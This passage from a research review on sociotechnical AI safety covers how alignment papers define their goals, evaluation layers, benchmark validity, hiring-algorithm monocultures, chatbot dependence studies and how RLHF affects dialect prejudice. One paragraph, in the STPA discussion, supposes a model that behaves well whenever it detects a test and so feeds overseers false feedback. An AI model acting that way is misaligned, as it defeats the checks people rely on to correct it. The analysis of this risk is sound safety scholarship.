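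Hardly any researchers in this field use the word "sociotechnical". The stem "sociotech" appears in four abstracts and no titles in the archive for those years. The category is therefore mostly Dönmez and Falenska's own. They use "sociotechnical alignment" for work on whether AI behaves in socially desirable ways, and annotators had to judge which papers qualified. The annotators' average agreement on this rose from a kappa of 0.57 in the first practice round to 0.73 in the second.

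The annotators also recorded each paper's goal for the model. The most common label was "underspecified" (69 papers), meaning that the abstract didn't state the goal clearly. Safety came second with 62 papers, while bias and fairness had 19. Papers could have more than one label.

Dönmez and Falenska also sorted the papers automatically by topic. The largest group, with 75 papers, was about optimising models for people's preferences. Another 45 were about bias, and 32 treated alignment as a set of safety constraints. In the safety group, the social part typically consists of a list of harmful prompts, examples of what the model should refuse, and a scoring guide. That would be roughly 11% of all the papers, though Dönmez and Falenska describe what is typical of the group and don't count the papers that fit the description. They also say researchers often take these standards from existing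 datasets without checking whether the standards suit the people who will use the model.

A list of prompts to refuse would do little to prevent harm from the welfare chatbot. It might include requests for help with benefit fraud, but it would not help a carer who never learns that she can claim benefits, because she has not typed a harmful prompt.

Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers say what behaviour they want from a model, which values or norms it should follow, and whose values or norms those are. If a hundred people in one country rated a model's answers, for example, researchers shouldn't call the result alignment with human values without explaining why those ratings could stand for everyone's. This would be a clear improvement, although Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that it wouldn't determine which values should take priority. Their recommendations are also mostly about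 the model's behaviour, so researchers could follow all of them without mentioning a caseworker or an appeal, which Dobbe would consider essential.

### An argument from inside the field

Some researchers whose main concern is human extinction also think that technical work needs a theory of society. Andrew Critch, one of them, argues that no technical advance in safety or alignment is safe in itself, because whether it helps depends on who uses it and how. For example, a method that makes a model more obedient also makes it more obedient to someone who wants help building a dangerous AI system.

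Such a method can have side effects even if companies don't misuse it. Critch points out that companies use improvements in alignment almost immediately, both to sell products that do what customers want and to build better tools for their own programmers. Safety research can therefore speed up the development of more powerful AI. Critch doesn't think this is always bad, and he was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because the release helped the public understand what was coming. But he thinks researchers have to work out the likely effects in each case and can't assume that everything called "safety" makes people safer.

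One could reply that a rough assumption is sometimes good enough, just as engineers treat ball bearings as perfect spheres although none are. If the main danger is that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI system follow instructions, research on obedience probably helps even if it also benefits a few people who would misuse AI. Someone who worries more about powerful people with obedient AI systems will find this less convincing. The reply also depends on a prediction about who will control AI and how they will use it, so it too needs a social model, even if a simple one.

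Critch offers no general method for building such a model. He says researchers have to think through how people will use their work. STPA is more specific, but it is easier to apply to a welfare chatbot than to a new training technique that thousands of companies may adopt.

### Can it be done, and would it scale?

Many engineers complain that sociotechnical advice is hard to put into practice. Andrus and colleagues partly agree, writing that knowing about the abstraction traps makes people more cautious but doesn't give them the tools to anticipate risks. They propose training graduate students in something like a medical or legal clinic, where students would work with real clients over a long period. This might produce better engineers in ten years, but it won't help teams that are preparing a release now.

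STPA partly answers the complaint because it produces requirements that an auditor can check, such as that a named official updates the chatbot before each rule change. However, many of the requirements in the welfare example are for the ministry, and an AI company's safety team can't hire the ministry's phone staff. The company could make adequate staffing a condition of sale, but it might lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't.

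A bigger problem is the number of settings. If 10,000 organisations use the model and each needs an analysis that takes a team three weeks, finishing them all within a year would require nearly 600 teams. The work is also hard to reuse. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed for one social context is not portable to another, and that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool.

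Some uses, such as asking a chatbot for a dinner recipe, don't need a full analysis. For important uses, the work is more manageable if each organisation does its own analysis, as building owners arrange their own fire inspections. Dobbe suggests that many safety-critical services should avoid general-purpose AI and use simpler systems that engineers can understand. That may be good advice for a benefits calculator, which mostly applies fixed rules, but a simple system won't work well for a claimant who explains her situation in her own words.

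At the Stanford workshop, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested a technical approach in which AI systems would conform to the norms of the communities around them, adapting as people do when they move between settings. Designers then wouldn't have to encode a single set of values, which could reduce the work for each new setting. But in a welfare office where staff distrust foreigners, such a system might pick up the same bias.

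Deciding where a system ends can also be hard. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued at the workshop that safety frameworks should cover the international supply chains behind AI, including developers' reliance on cheap labour in poorer countries. A ministry analysing its chatbot would probably consider only its own claimants. That would make the analysis more manageable, but it would miss any harm to the workers who labelled the training data.

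Studying one context after another may also do little about a system that resists correction. STPA assumes that the people in charge get accurate feedback. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would give them false feedback, and safeguards that relied on those tests could fail in every setting at once. An analyst could include this among the loss scenarios, but a diagram of the ministry wouldn't show whether the model was doing it. Finding out would take experiments on the model and its inner workings. The analyst could still limit the damage, for instance by making sure that the chatbot can't stop anyone's payments and that caseworkers can do their jobs when it is switched off.

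## How are social harms measured, and what do the measures miss?

Most tests for social harm examine a model's answers one at a time. They can catch a racist reply or a false statement, but they miss harms that appear only after people have relied on a system for months, or when many organisations use the same one. Studies of those harms are slow and expensive, and even the good ones leave doubts about what caused the harm.

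### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) sort evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its parts, including its training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the model. The systemic impact layer covers effects on the systems around the model, from a single clinic to a national economy.

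False information illustrates how the layers differ. At the capability layer, researchers can test how often a model makes false statements. Whether anyone believes those statements depends on who reads them and whether the product labels AI-generated material, so researchers have to study people to find out. One set of experiments found that people believed fake video more readily than fake text. Damage to public trust depends on still other factors, such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions, and researchers have to look for it in society at large.

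Some effects are too small to find in individual users but large across a population. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of one user in 200. An experiment with 100 people would probably miss the effect, but if 40 million voters used the chatbot, it would change 200,000 votes. Effects on this scale are also the hardest to trace to AI, because so much else in society changes at the same time. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies, since a system's direct effects may not be known until after its release.

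The layers are ordered, but researchers don't have to finish one before starting the next. A low error rate at the capability layer is no reason to skip the others. With the welfare chatbot, for example, a carer could lose money because an accurate answer sent her to an understaffed phone line.

### Where the tests cluster

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations published from 2018 through 2023. Most examined a model's output in isolation. Studies of human interaction and systemic effects were rare, though more common for economic and environmental harms and for threats to people's autonomy.

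The tests were also narrow within the capability layer. The vast majority assessed only text, four assessed audio, and none assessed video. Researchers have found that speech recognisers work worse for some dialects, but Rauh and colleagues found no tool for checking whether AI-generated speech has the same problem. Of the 95 tests for toxic content and misrepresentation of groups, 23% measured bias by checking which occupations a model associates with men and with women. Few covered age, religion, disability or social class.

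Rauh and colleagues think convenience explains part of this pattern. AI developers know automated benchmarks well. Outsiders can send questions to a commercial model through its public interface but can't inspect its training data or filters.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

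The gap between the scores of developers' reports and outside studies is probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers, which are likely to be detailed, while a developer's report scores 0 for every subject it leaves out. The scores also measure how fully people describe a test, not how good the test is.

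Results for individual subjects are more informative. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data workers and moderators, and outsiders can't supply this information because they don't know whom the company hired. Developers' average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The score for bias has been more erratic, rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, though the later figure covers only 11 models.

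Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One company employee said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay", and that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it is consistent with the decline in environmental reporting, which companies had already shown they could do.

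Reuel and colleagues left effects on people and society out of their count because those effects depend on how others use a model, so there is no newer figure for how many tests cover each layer. The most recent critiques suggest that the old pattern persists. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current safety benchmarks are inadequate for claiming that a system is safe to deploy.

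Even tests of a model's output may not test the product people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's answers change depending on how the tester accesses it and whether it can search the web. Benchmarks often use the programming interface and count correct answers, so testers won't notice that the public version cites poor sources or answers the same question differently on different days.

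### Does a test measure what its name says?

Social scientists ask whether a test captures the idea it claims to measure, a property they call construct validity. For example, an English vocabulary quiz is not a valid test of intelligence for someone who grew up speaking Tamil. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), computer scientists more often take validity to mean that a model meets a metric they fixed in advance, without interference from noise. A result can be valid in that sense even if the metric measures the wrong thing.

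Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, want machine-learning researchers to borrow the social scientists' habits. They separate debates about what a concept means from debates about how to turn it into a test. With "bias", people first have to decide whether they mean insulting stereotypes, worse service for some groups, or unequal decisions. Only then can they ask whether a set of questions measures it. Splitting the debate also lets more people take part, because a tenant who can't write a benchmark may still know what unfair treatment by a landlord looks like. (Some communities have gone further and written benchmarks themselves.)

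Two well-known bias benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias, show what goes wrong when researchers skip the debate about meaning. Both were designed to test coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair," "she" refers to the mechanic, but a model that has learned to expect male mechanics may choose the customer. By comparing results for "he" and "she" across many occupations, researchers can measure how much stereotypes distort this one task.

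Both benchmarks are reasonable tests of pronouns, but Rauh and colleagues found that developers now commonly use them to measure social bias in general, and that the same idea has spread to image generators. A model could get every pronoun right and still mock a religion, misunderstand a dialect, or give a lower score to a CV with a name common among Black Americans. If its developer reports a good result under the heading "bias", a hospital that wants to buy the model may think someone has checked for all of these problems.

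Developers reuse benchmarks because it saves time. Rauh and colleagues trace one test of sentiment bias from a 2019 study to OpenAI's GPT-3, then to DeepMind's Gopher with more prompts, and then to Google's PaLM 2, where developers used the prompts to test for toxicity in several languages. Reuse makes models easier to compare, but it can also lead a whole industry to look for what one team chose to measure for a narrow purpose.

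Using a language model to grade another model's answers is cheap, but the grader may miss the same insults as the first model if both were trained on similar text. Rauh and colleagues recommend checking automated grades against human ones.

A precise score can still mean little. One safety researcher complained to Bo and colleagues that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as "the metric for goodness". Better testing habits are part of the remedy. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a new platform for testing AI's effects on people, calls for testers to define explicitly what each test measures and to be open about how they ran it. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws a lesson from aerospace, transport and drug testing, where engineers and scientists kept revising their measures as they learned how products performed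 in the real world.

### Ten employers and one model

A valid test of individual decisions can miss a harm that depends on how the decisions are correlated. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them at the screening stage. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, so they would all reject about one person. If the employers all use the same model, and it gives an applicant the same result every time, they all reject the same 500 people.

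An auditor who examines each employer separately cannot distinguish the two cases. Every employer rejects 50% of applicants in both cases, and the error rates and the gaps between men and women can also be identical.

Researchers call the second case an algorithmic monoculture, after farms that plant a single crop. The term comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which models firms that choose between a shared, more accurate ranking of candidates and their own less accurate ones. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that people will get more uniform results when the systems used to evaluate them share components, such as training data, even if the systems aren't identical. Weidinger and colleagues give monoculture as an example of an effect that emerges only at the systemic layer.

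It is less clear how much harm a monoculture does. Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued that critics exaggerate the harm (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that if the number of jobs stays the same, so does the number of people without one. This would be the case if each employer in the example hired ten people.

| | Independent decisions | One shared model |
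|---|---|---|
| Applicants each employer screens out | 500 | 500 |
| Applicants all ten screen out | About 1 | 500 |
| Applicants hired | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants still without a job | 900 | 900 |

The shared model changes who gets interviews, and may change who gets hired, but it doesn't increase unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can give someone practice and confidence, but they think an interview that doesn't lead to a job is often worth little.

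They also question whether a monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole racial or social group. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom of its ranking, a single shared algorithm will certainly exclude that group, while a mixture might let some of its members through. If none of the algorithms is so biased, the shared one can't exclude an entire group, but a mixture still could by chance. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. Their main concession, about information, is that ten equally good algorithms make different mistakes, so one can still rate a strong candidate highly when another underrates them.

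This defence works better for a single round of hiring than for a working life. If the 500 rejected applicants apply again next month, the same model screens them, and enough other people are looking for work, they may be rejected again. If employers decided independently, the rejections would be spread across more people over time. The unemployment rate would be the same in both cases, but long unemployment harms people more than a short spell because it uses up their savings, damages their health and leads some of them to stop looking for work.

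### An audit of real hiring decisions

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested the idea on 4.2 million real applications made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the way at least 50 of the client's current employees play the games from the way random people in pymetrics's database do. The model then recommends some applicants, and employers seldom look at the rest.

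The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If decisions were independent and every job had that rejection rate, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected from all four, and about 0.02% of those who applied for ten would be rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. This calculation is rough because jobs differ in how selective they are, but Bommasani and colleagues used each job's own rejection rate and still found more people rejected everywhere than would be expected by chance, however many jobs they applied for.

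pymetrics keeps a person's game results for 330 days and reuses them for that person's next application. In some cases, different employers also used the same model, so an applicant who thought she had a second chance was certain to get the same score.

The shared vendor's contribution to the pattern is harder to determine. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate would get more rejections than chance predicts from any ten competent employers. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company ignored matched what chance predicts. But those researchers had tried to make the invented CVs equally appealing apart from details such as race and gender, which removed most of the differences in ability that would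 make honest employers agree. The comparison therefore probably overstates the vendor's effect. Bommasani and colleagues didn't check whether the games predict good work, so their results can't separate fair agreement from shared error.

They also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. Because the models always produce the same output for the same data, pymetrics could run 939 applicants through 495 of them. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs connected with their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

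The same data show how an average can hide discrimination. American regulators look more closely at a hiring process if a group's success rate is below four fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so pymetrics passes. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately, 10.6% of jobs failed for Black applicants, and those jobs had received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. Similarly, a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal overall figures for men and women.

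The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, so a test for racial terms or stereotypes in the models would have found none.

These results cover one company's recommendations, mostly to large employers, and end in 2022, before firms began to use language models widely. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think this made them underestimate the problem, because they had to leave out jobs where too few applicants stated it. The data also don't include employers' final choices, so they can't show how many people ended up without work.

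### Following people who use chatbots

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is even harder to see in a single answer. Most safety tests judge individual replies to prompts that researchers wrote, according to the reviews summarised in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). Each reply to a lonely user might be kind and sensible, but she could still be harmed if she has had forty conversations that week and has stopped calling her sister.

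Researchers who skip studies of people can also be wrong about what helps. Bo and colleagues cite the example of explainable AI, which develops ways for a system to give reasons for its answers. Engineers assumed that explanations would help people use AI more wisely, but when others tested this with real users, explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions.

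Large experiments with human participants have become more common since 2025, when researchers from OpenAI and MIT published a randomised trial on the psychological and social effects, including loneliness, of using chatbots over an extended period. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that flattering chatbots made users more dependent and less inclined to act for others' benefit.

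Random assignment matters because lonely people may turn to chatbots for company. A survey that finds heavy users are lonelier can't show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. If researchers randomly assign some people a warm, talkative chatbot and others a neutral one, and the first group ends up lonelier, the chatbot's manner is the likely cause.

Random assignment shows only the effects of what researchers assign. People in a trial of chatbot styles usually still choose how long to talk, so if the heaviest users in both groups finish the loneliest, the trial can't show whether heavy use made them lonelier. And if everyone in the trial gets a chatbot, the results can't show how they would have felt without one. Cheng and colleagues' result on helping others concerns intentions, which people don't always act on.

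Trials also miss rare harms. If one user in 2,000 becomes seriously dependent, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 40% chance of including at least one such person, and it could not prove that the chatbot was responsible. Yet at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and the same rate among them would mean at least 350,000 cases. Volunteers studied for a few weeks may also differ from a teenager who has talked to the same character for two years.

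Companies can look for rare cases in their own records. In 2026, Anthropic analysed conversations with its Claude models for signs of disempowerment, in which a person surrenders some of their judgement to the system. For example, a man might ask a chatbot whether his wife respects him, accept its answer without question, and send her the message it drafts word for word.

Records like these have the great advantage of showing how people behave when no researcher has recruited them. But they contain only the conversation, so they can't show whether the man sent the message, whether he regretted it, or whether he would have taken equally bad advice from a friend. They also leave out people who use another company's product. Comparing users who have many such conversations with users who have few wouldn't establish the cause either, because people in a crisis may both ask for more advice and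 follow it more readily.

Rare harms are also hard to measure accurately. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is truly disempowering, and an automated classifier catches all of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 1,000 real cases and 9,990 false ones. Unless people check a sample by hand, the company could overestimate the harm about elevenfold. A classifier that misses many real cases could instead lead it to underestimate the harm.

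The meaning of "disempowerment" is unsettled. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that the line between technology that adds to people's power to act and technology that reduces it is "very fine" and unclear. The researcher wanted a collection of indicators instead of a single benchmark. This seems right, since a person who lets a chatbot fill in a tax form and one who lets it decide whether to leave a marriage have both delegated a decision, but only the second has obviously lost something.

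### Why safety researchers seldom study people

Studies of people seem useful, but they are rare in published safety research. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. In every discipline, researchers valued such studies more than they practised them. They especially wanted to do more studies in real settings, rather than in laboratories.

Respondents rated how much each of several obstacles had affected their own work, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly).

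| Obstacle | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Ethics compliance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 | 0.8 |

One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to AI. These figures come from only two people, and the second study was unusually expensive, but a student with a small budget could still write many benchmark papers for the price of one experiment.

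Studying people also takes a long time. One interviewee's colleague wanted to give up large studies of people and return to benchmarks, because a benchmark takes a few months "and then it's done". Another interviewee estimated that field research might take ten times as long as other studies and reach fewer people, because it depends on building partnerships with hospitals or other organisations. Recruits can be hard to find, and some lie about their qualifications to get into a study. Developers keep updating their models, so a careful study may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

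Ethics review adds delay, and technical researchers rated it a much bigger obstacle than researchers trained in sociotechnical methods did (1.6 against 0.7). Both groups face similar rules at universities, so the difference probably has a lot to do with experience, since tasks like writing a consent form are slow the first time. Non-profits and companies often have no review board, which makes it hard for them to run risky studies responsibly.

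Researchers' training also affects what they accept as evidence. In the survey, technical researchers were less inclined than sociotechnical researchers to prefer studies of people, and some distrusted interviews, which seemed to them easier to manipulate than numbers. Some of their doubts are reasonable. A policy manager who supports such research called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a bad trial can be more misleading than none. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a weak study look well grounded.

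Respondents rated pressure to publish low as an explanation, although it is a popular one. A few interviewees felt that pressure strongly. One, who worked in a very theoretical group, feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as "woman" research. Supervisors discouraged others from working with human subjects. Students may feel such pressure more than the average ratings suggest, because they depend on one supervisor for money, contacts and approval.

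Bo and colleagues' survey probably understates resistance to studying users. They recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, and people who see no point in such research had less reason to reply. About 71% of respondents worked at universities, so the results are weak evidence about companies, which have the most data on how people use AI.

Some obstacles have practical solutions. The policy manager's organisation has no review board, so it pays for student fellowships at universities that have one. Access to company data is harder to arrange, but the hiring study shows it is possible. Its data agreement gave pymetrics no right to edit, restrict or veto the research, and the researchers got data on millions of real decisions without recruiting any participants. They still needed a company willing to share its data, and their access ended in December 2025.

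## Can alignment training itself harm communities?

Alignment training can harm a community. This is clearest when training combines many people's choices into one score and a majority outvotes the people an answer demeans. Models also keep prejudices about dialects after training, though it is less certain that the training makes those prejudices worse.

### How votes become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers rank a model's answers by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*). The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

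Suppose a user asks for a joke for a wedding speech. Answer X makes fun of a regional accent, and answer Y doesn't. Of 100 raters, 80 find X funnier. The other 20 have that accent and choose Y because X demeans them. Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_X − r_Y))

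Here r_X and r_Y are the rewards for the two answers. The formula fits the raters' choices best when it predicts that 80% prefer X, which requires r_X to exceed r_Y by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Without the penalty, the model might find strange text that scores well by accident. If *p* is the probability of answering X, and X and Y were equally likely at the start, training tries to maximise

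*p* × ln 4 − β × D(*p*)

where D(*p*) measures how far the model has moved (its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original) and β is the weight of the penalty. Raising *p* a little earns reward at a rate of ln 4 and adds to the penalty at a rate of β × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). At the optimum the two rates are equal, so the odds of X over Y are 4^(1/β).

With a penalty weight of 1, the trained model chooses X by 4 to 1, matching the raters' split. With a weight of 0.1, the odds rise to 4^10, or about a million to one, so the model tells the joke almost every time even though one rater in five objected to it. Real training is less predictable, because developers usually stop before the optimum and a model chooses among many possible answers, but a lower penalty still pushes the model toward the majority's preference.

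If Y is a wrong answer to a sum and 20 raters chose it by mistake, near-certainty is what a developer wants. But the formula has the same inputs when 20 raters object to a joke, so it handles their objection as an error. It also doesn't account for how much people care. If 80 people each gain one unit of enjoyment from the joke and 20 people each lose ten, X does more harm than good, but the comparison is still 80 votes to 20.

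Recruiting more raters from the minority has limited benefit, because even a perfectly representative panel, which makes the vote fair, would still outvote the people with the accent. If 45 of the 100 raters objected, the model with a weight of 0.1 would still favor X by about 7 to 1.

The raters' instructions can add to the problem. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise Anthropic researchers who wrote in 2022 that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". That instruction doesn't settle whether mocking an accent is a harm, so the majority of raters decide by default, based on what they find funny. A rater who must pick the less harmful of two answers also can't report that both are demeaning. The Bradley-Terry formula couldn't use that report anyway, because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards.

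### What feedback training did to dialect prejudice

The best-known evidence about alignment training and prejudice comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The paper adapted a test in which linguists play people the same message in two dialects and ask them to describe the speaker. The researchers showed 12 language models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. They then measured how likely each model was to describe the tweet's author with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with matching meanings, and a second set without matches. One pair contrasted "I be so happy when I wake up" with "I am so happy".

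The models associated African American English with worse traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When they had to choose a sentence for first-degree murder, they chose death for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These figures show that dialect alone was enough to change the decision, but they can't predict what a legal tool would do, because no court works like this. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the models weren't simply reacting against any unusual English.

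To study the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. They measured overt stereotypes by asking the models about African Americans directly, and covert stereotypes through dialect. The table gives the average favourability of the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with the group, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The figures come from the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

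| Stereotypes | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, when the question names the group | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert, when only the dialect identifies it | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes improved greatly, while the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training hides the racism without removing it. A developer who tests a model only by asking about race would see the improvement and might think the problem was solved.

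This is evidence that the training concealed the prejudice, not that it deepened it. Hofmann and colleagues write in their discussion that models trained with feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but the increase they measured could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.3). They also compared only one pair of models, using nine prompts. GPT-3.5 was a newer model that may have differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so even the large change in overt stereotypes may not be entirely due to feedback.

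### What newer tests have found

Studies from 2026 confirm that dialect prejudice persists in newer models, but they complicate the contrast between overt and covert prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets with LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. All three models favoured standard English when they scored the tweets separately, mostly with small or moderate effects.

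The gap generally grew when a model saw both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%. In other versions of LLaMA, side-by-side comparison didn't always increase covert bias. An employer ranking applicants would probably have a model compare them side by side, so tests that show one text at a time may underestimate the harm.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and they present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' result. But the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, whereas Kondapally and colleagues added a dialect label to a tweet already written in the dialect. A model could have learned to praise a group when asked about it and still mark down writing labeled as being in that group's dialect.

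In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) looked at housing. They took 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured how likely ten open-weight models were to describe the writer as, for example, a "reliable" tenant or a "dangerous" neighbour. On average, negative words were about 17% more likely for African American English than for standard American English, and about 13% more likely for Nigerian Pidgin. But they were about 15% less likely for Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings. The prestige of a dialect therefore seems to matter as well as its speakers' identity.

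These effects are small. Abdullah and Orji ran the same test with statements that should be irrelevant to a landlord, such as liking red or liking blue, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of these statements. Nigerian Pidgin also raised the probability of opposite words, making both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate and increasing "reliable" more than "unreliable" for a tenant. This looks more like unfamiliarity with the text than a settled stereotype. The most worrying result is that "foreign" was 135% more likely for a neighbour who wrote in Pidgin. The models only supplied probabilities for words and made no decisions about tenants.

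Safety training may also lead models to treat people differently depending on how they reveal their identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open-weight models refused more requests when users said they were Black. When the request instead included a sentence in imitation African American English, refusals nearly disappeared, but the answers were less sanitised. They suspect that safety training has taught the models to react to words that name a group. If so, users who state their race get less help, while those who signal it only through dialect may get more hostile material. Haq and Saldías represented the dialect with a single slangy sentence, refined with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results.

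These three studies mostly describe finished models, so they can show that prejudice remains after alignment training but not how the training changed it. The models are also smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026.

### Reward models and toxicity filters

Reward models offer more direct evidence because they are part of the training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English and checked whether the models still picked the better answer. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

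Some of the mistakes concerned safety. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher if the conversation was in standard English, but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher if it was in African American English. A language model trained on such rewards could learn to protect people less well when the conversation is in dialect.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models score standard English higher than African American English. All 17 models did when the African American English text was machine-translated. When people had written the text, only six did, while nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. Speakers of the dialect had rated the translations as only moderately natural, so awkward writing may have lowered their scores. The human-written texts also had no prompts, which makes their scores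 harder to interpret. Overall, the evidence that reward models are less accurate on African American English is stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower.

The evidence about toxicity filters, which score text for insults and hate, is older and broader. Mire and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, which found such systems more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. According to Abdullah and Orji, work from 2021 found the same problem in texts with equivalent meanings, and standard methods for removing bias did not solve it.

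A filter can silence people when a forum uses it to screen posts, because it may delete a friendly message over a word that is harmless among the people using it. When a developer uses a filter to clean training data, it can also remove text written in a dialect, and the resulting model may understand that dialect less well. Haq and Saldías summarise research by Nicholas Deas and colleagues, who found that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately removed African American English from training data, and that the dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Filters can't explain all of that scarcity, since many dialect speakers write formal documents in standard English.

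*Whose Safety?* found that researchers present these side effects as ethics problems, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could miss them in its own tools.

Alignment can also widen gaps between countries. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that common alignment methods created disparities between English dialects and between the opinions of different countries, but also improved performance in several languages. A chatbot might therefore serve a speaker of Nigerian English better after alignment, yet improve even more for an American user. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether her service is compared with what she had before or with what the American gets.

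### The people who do the labelling

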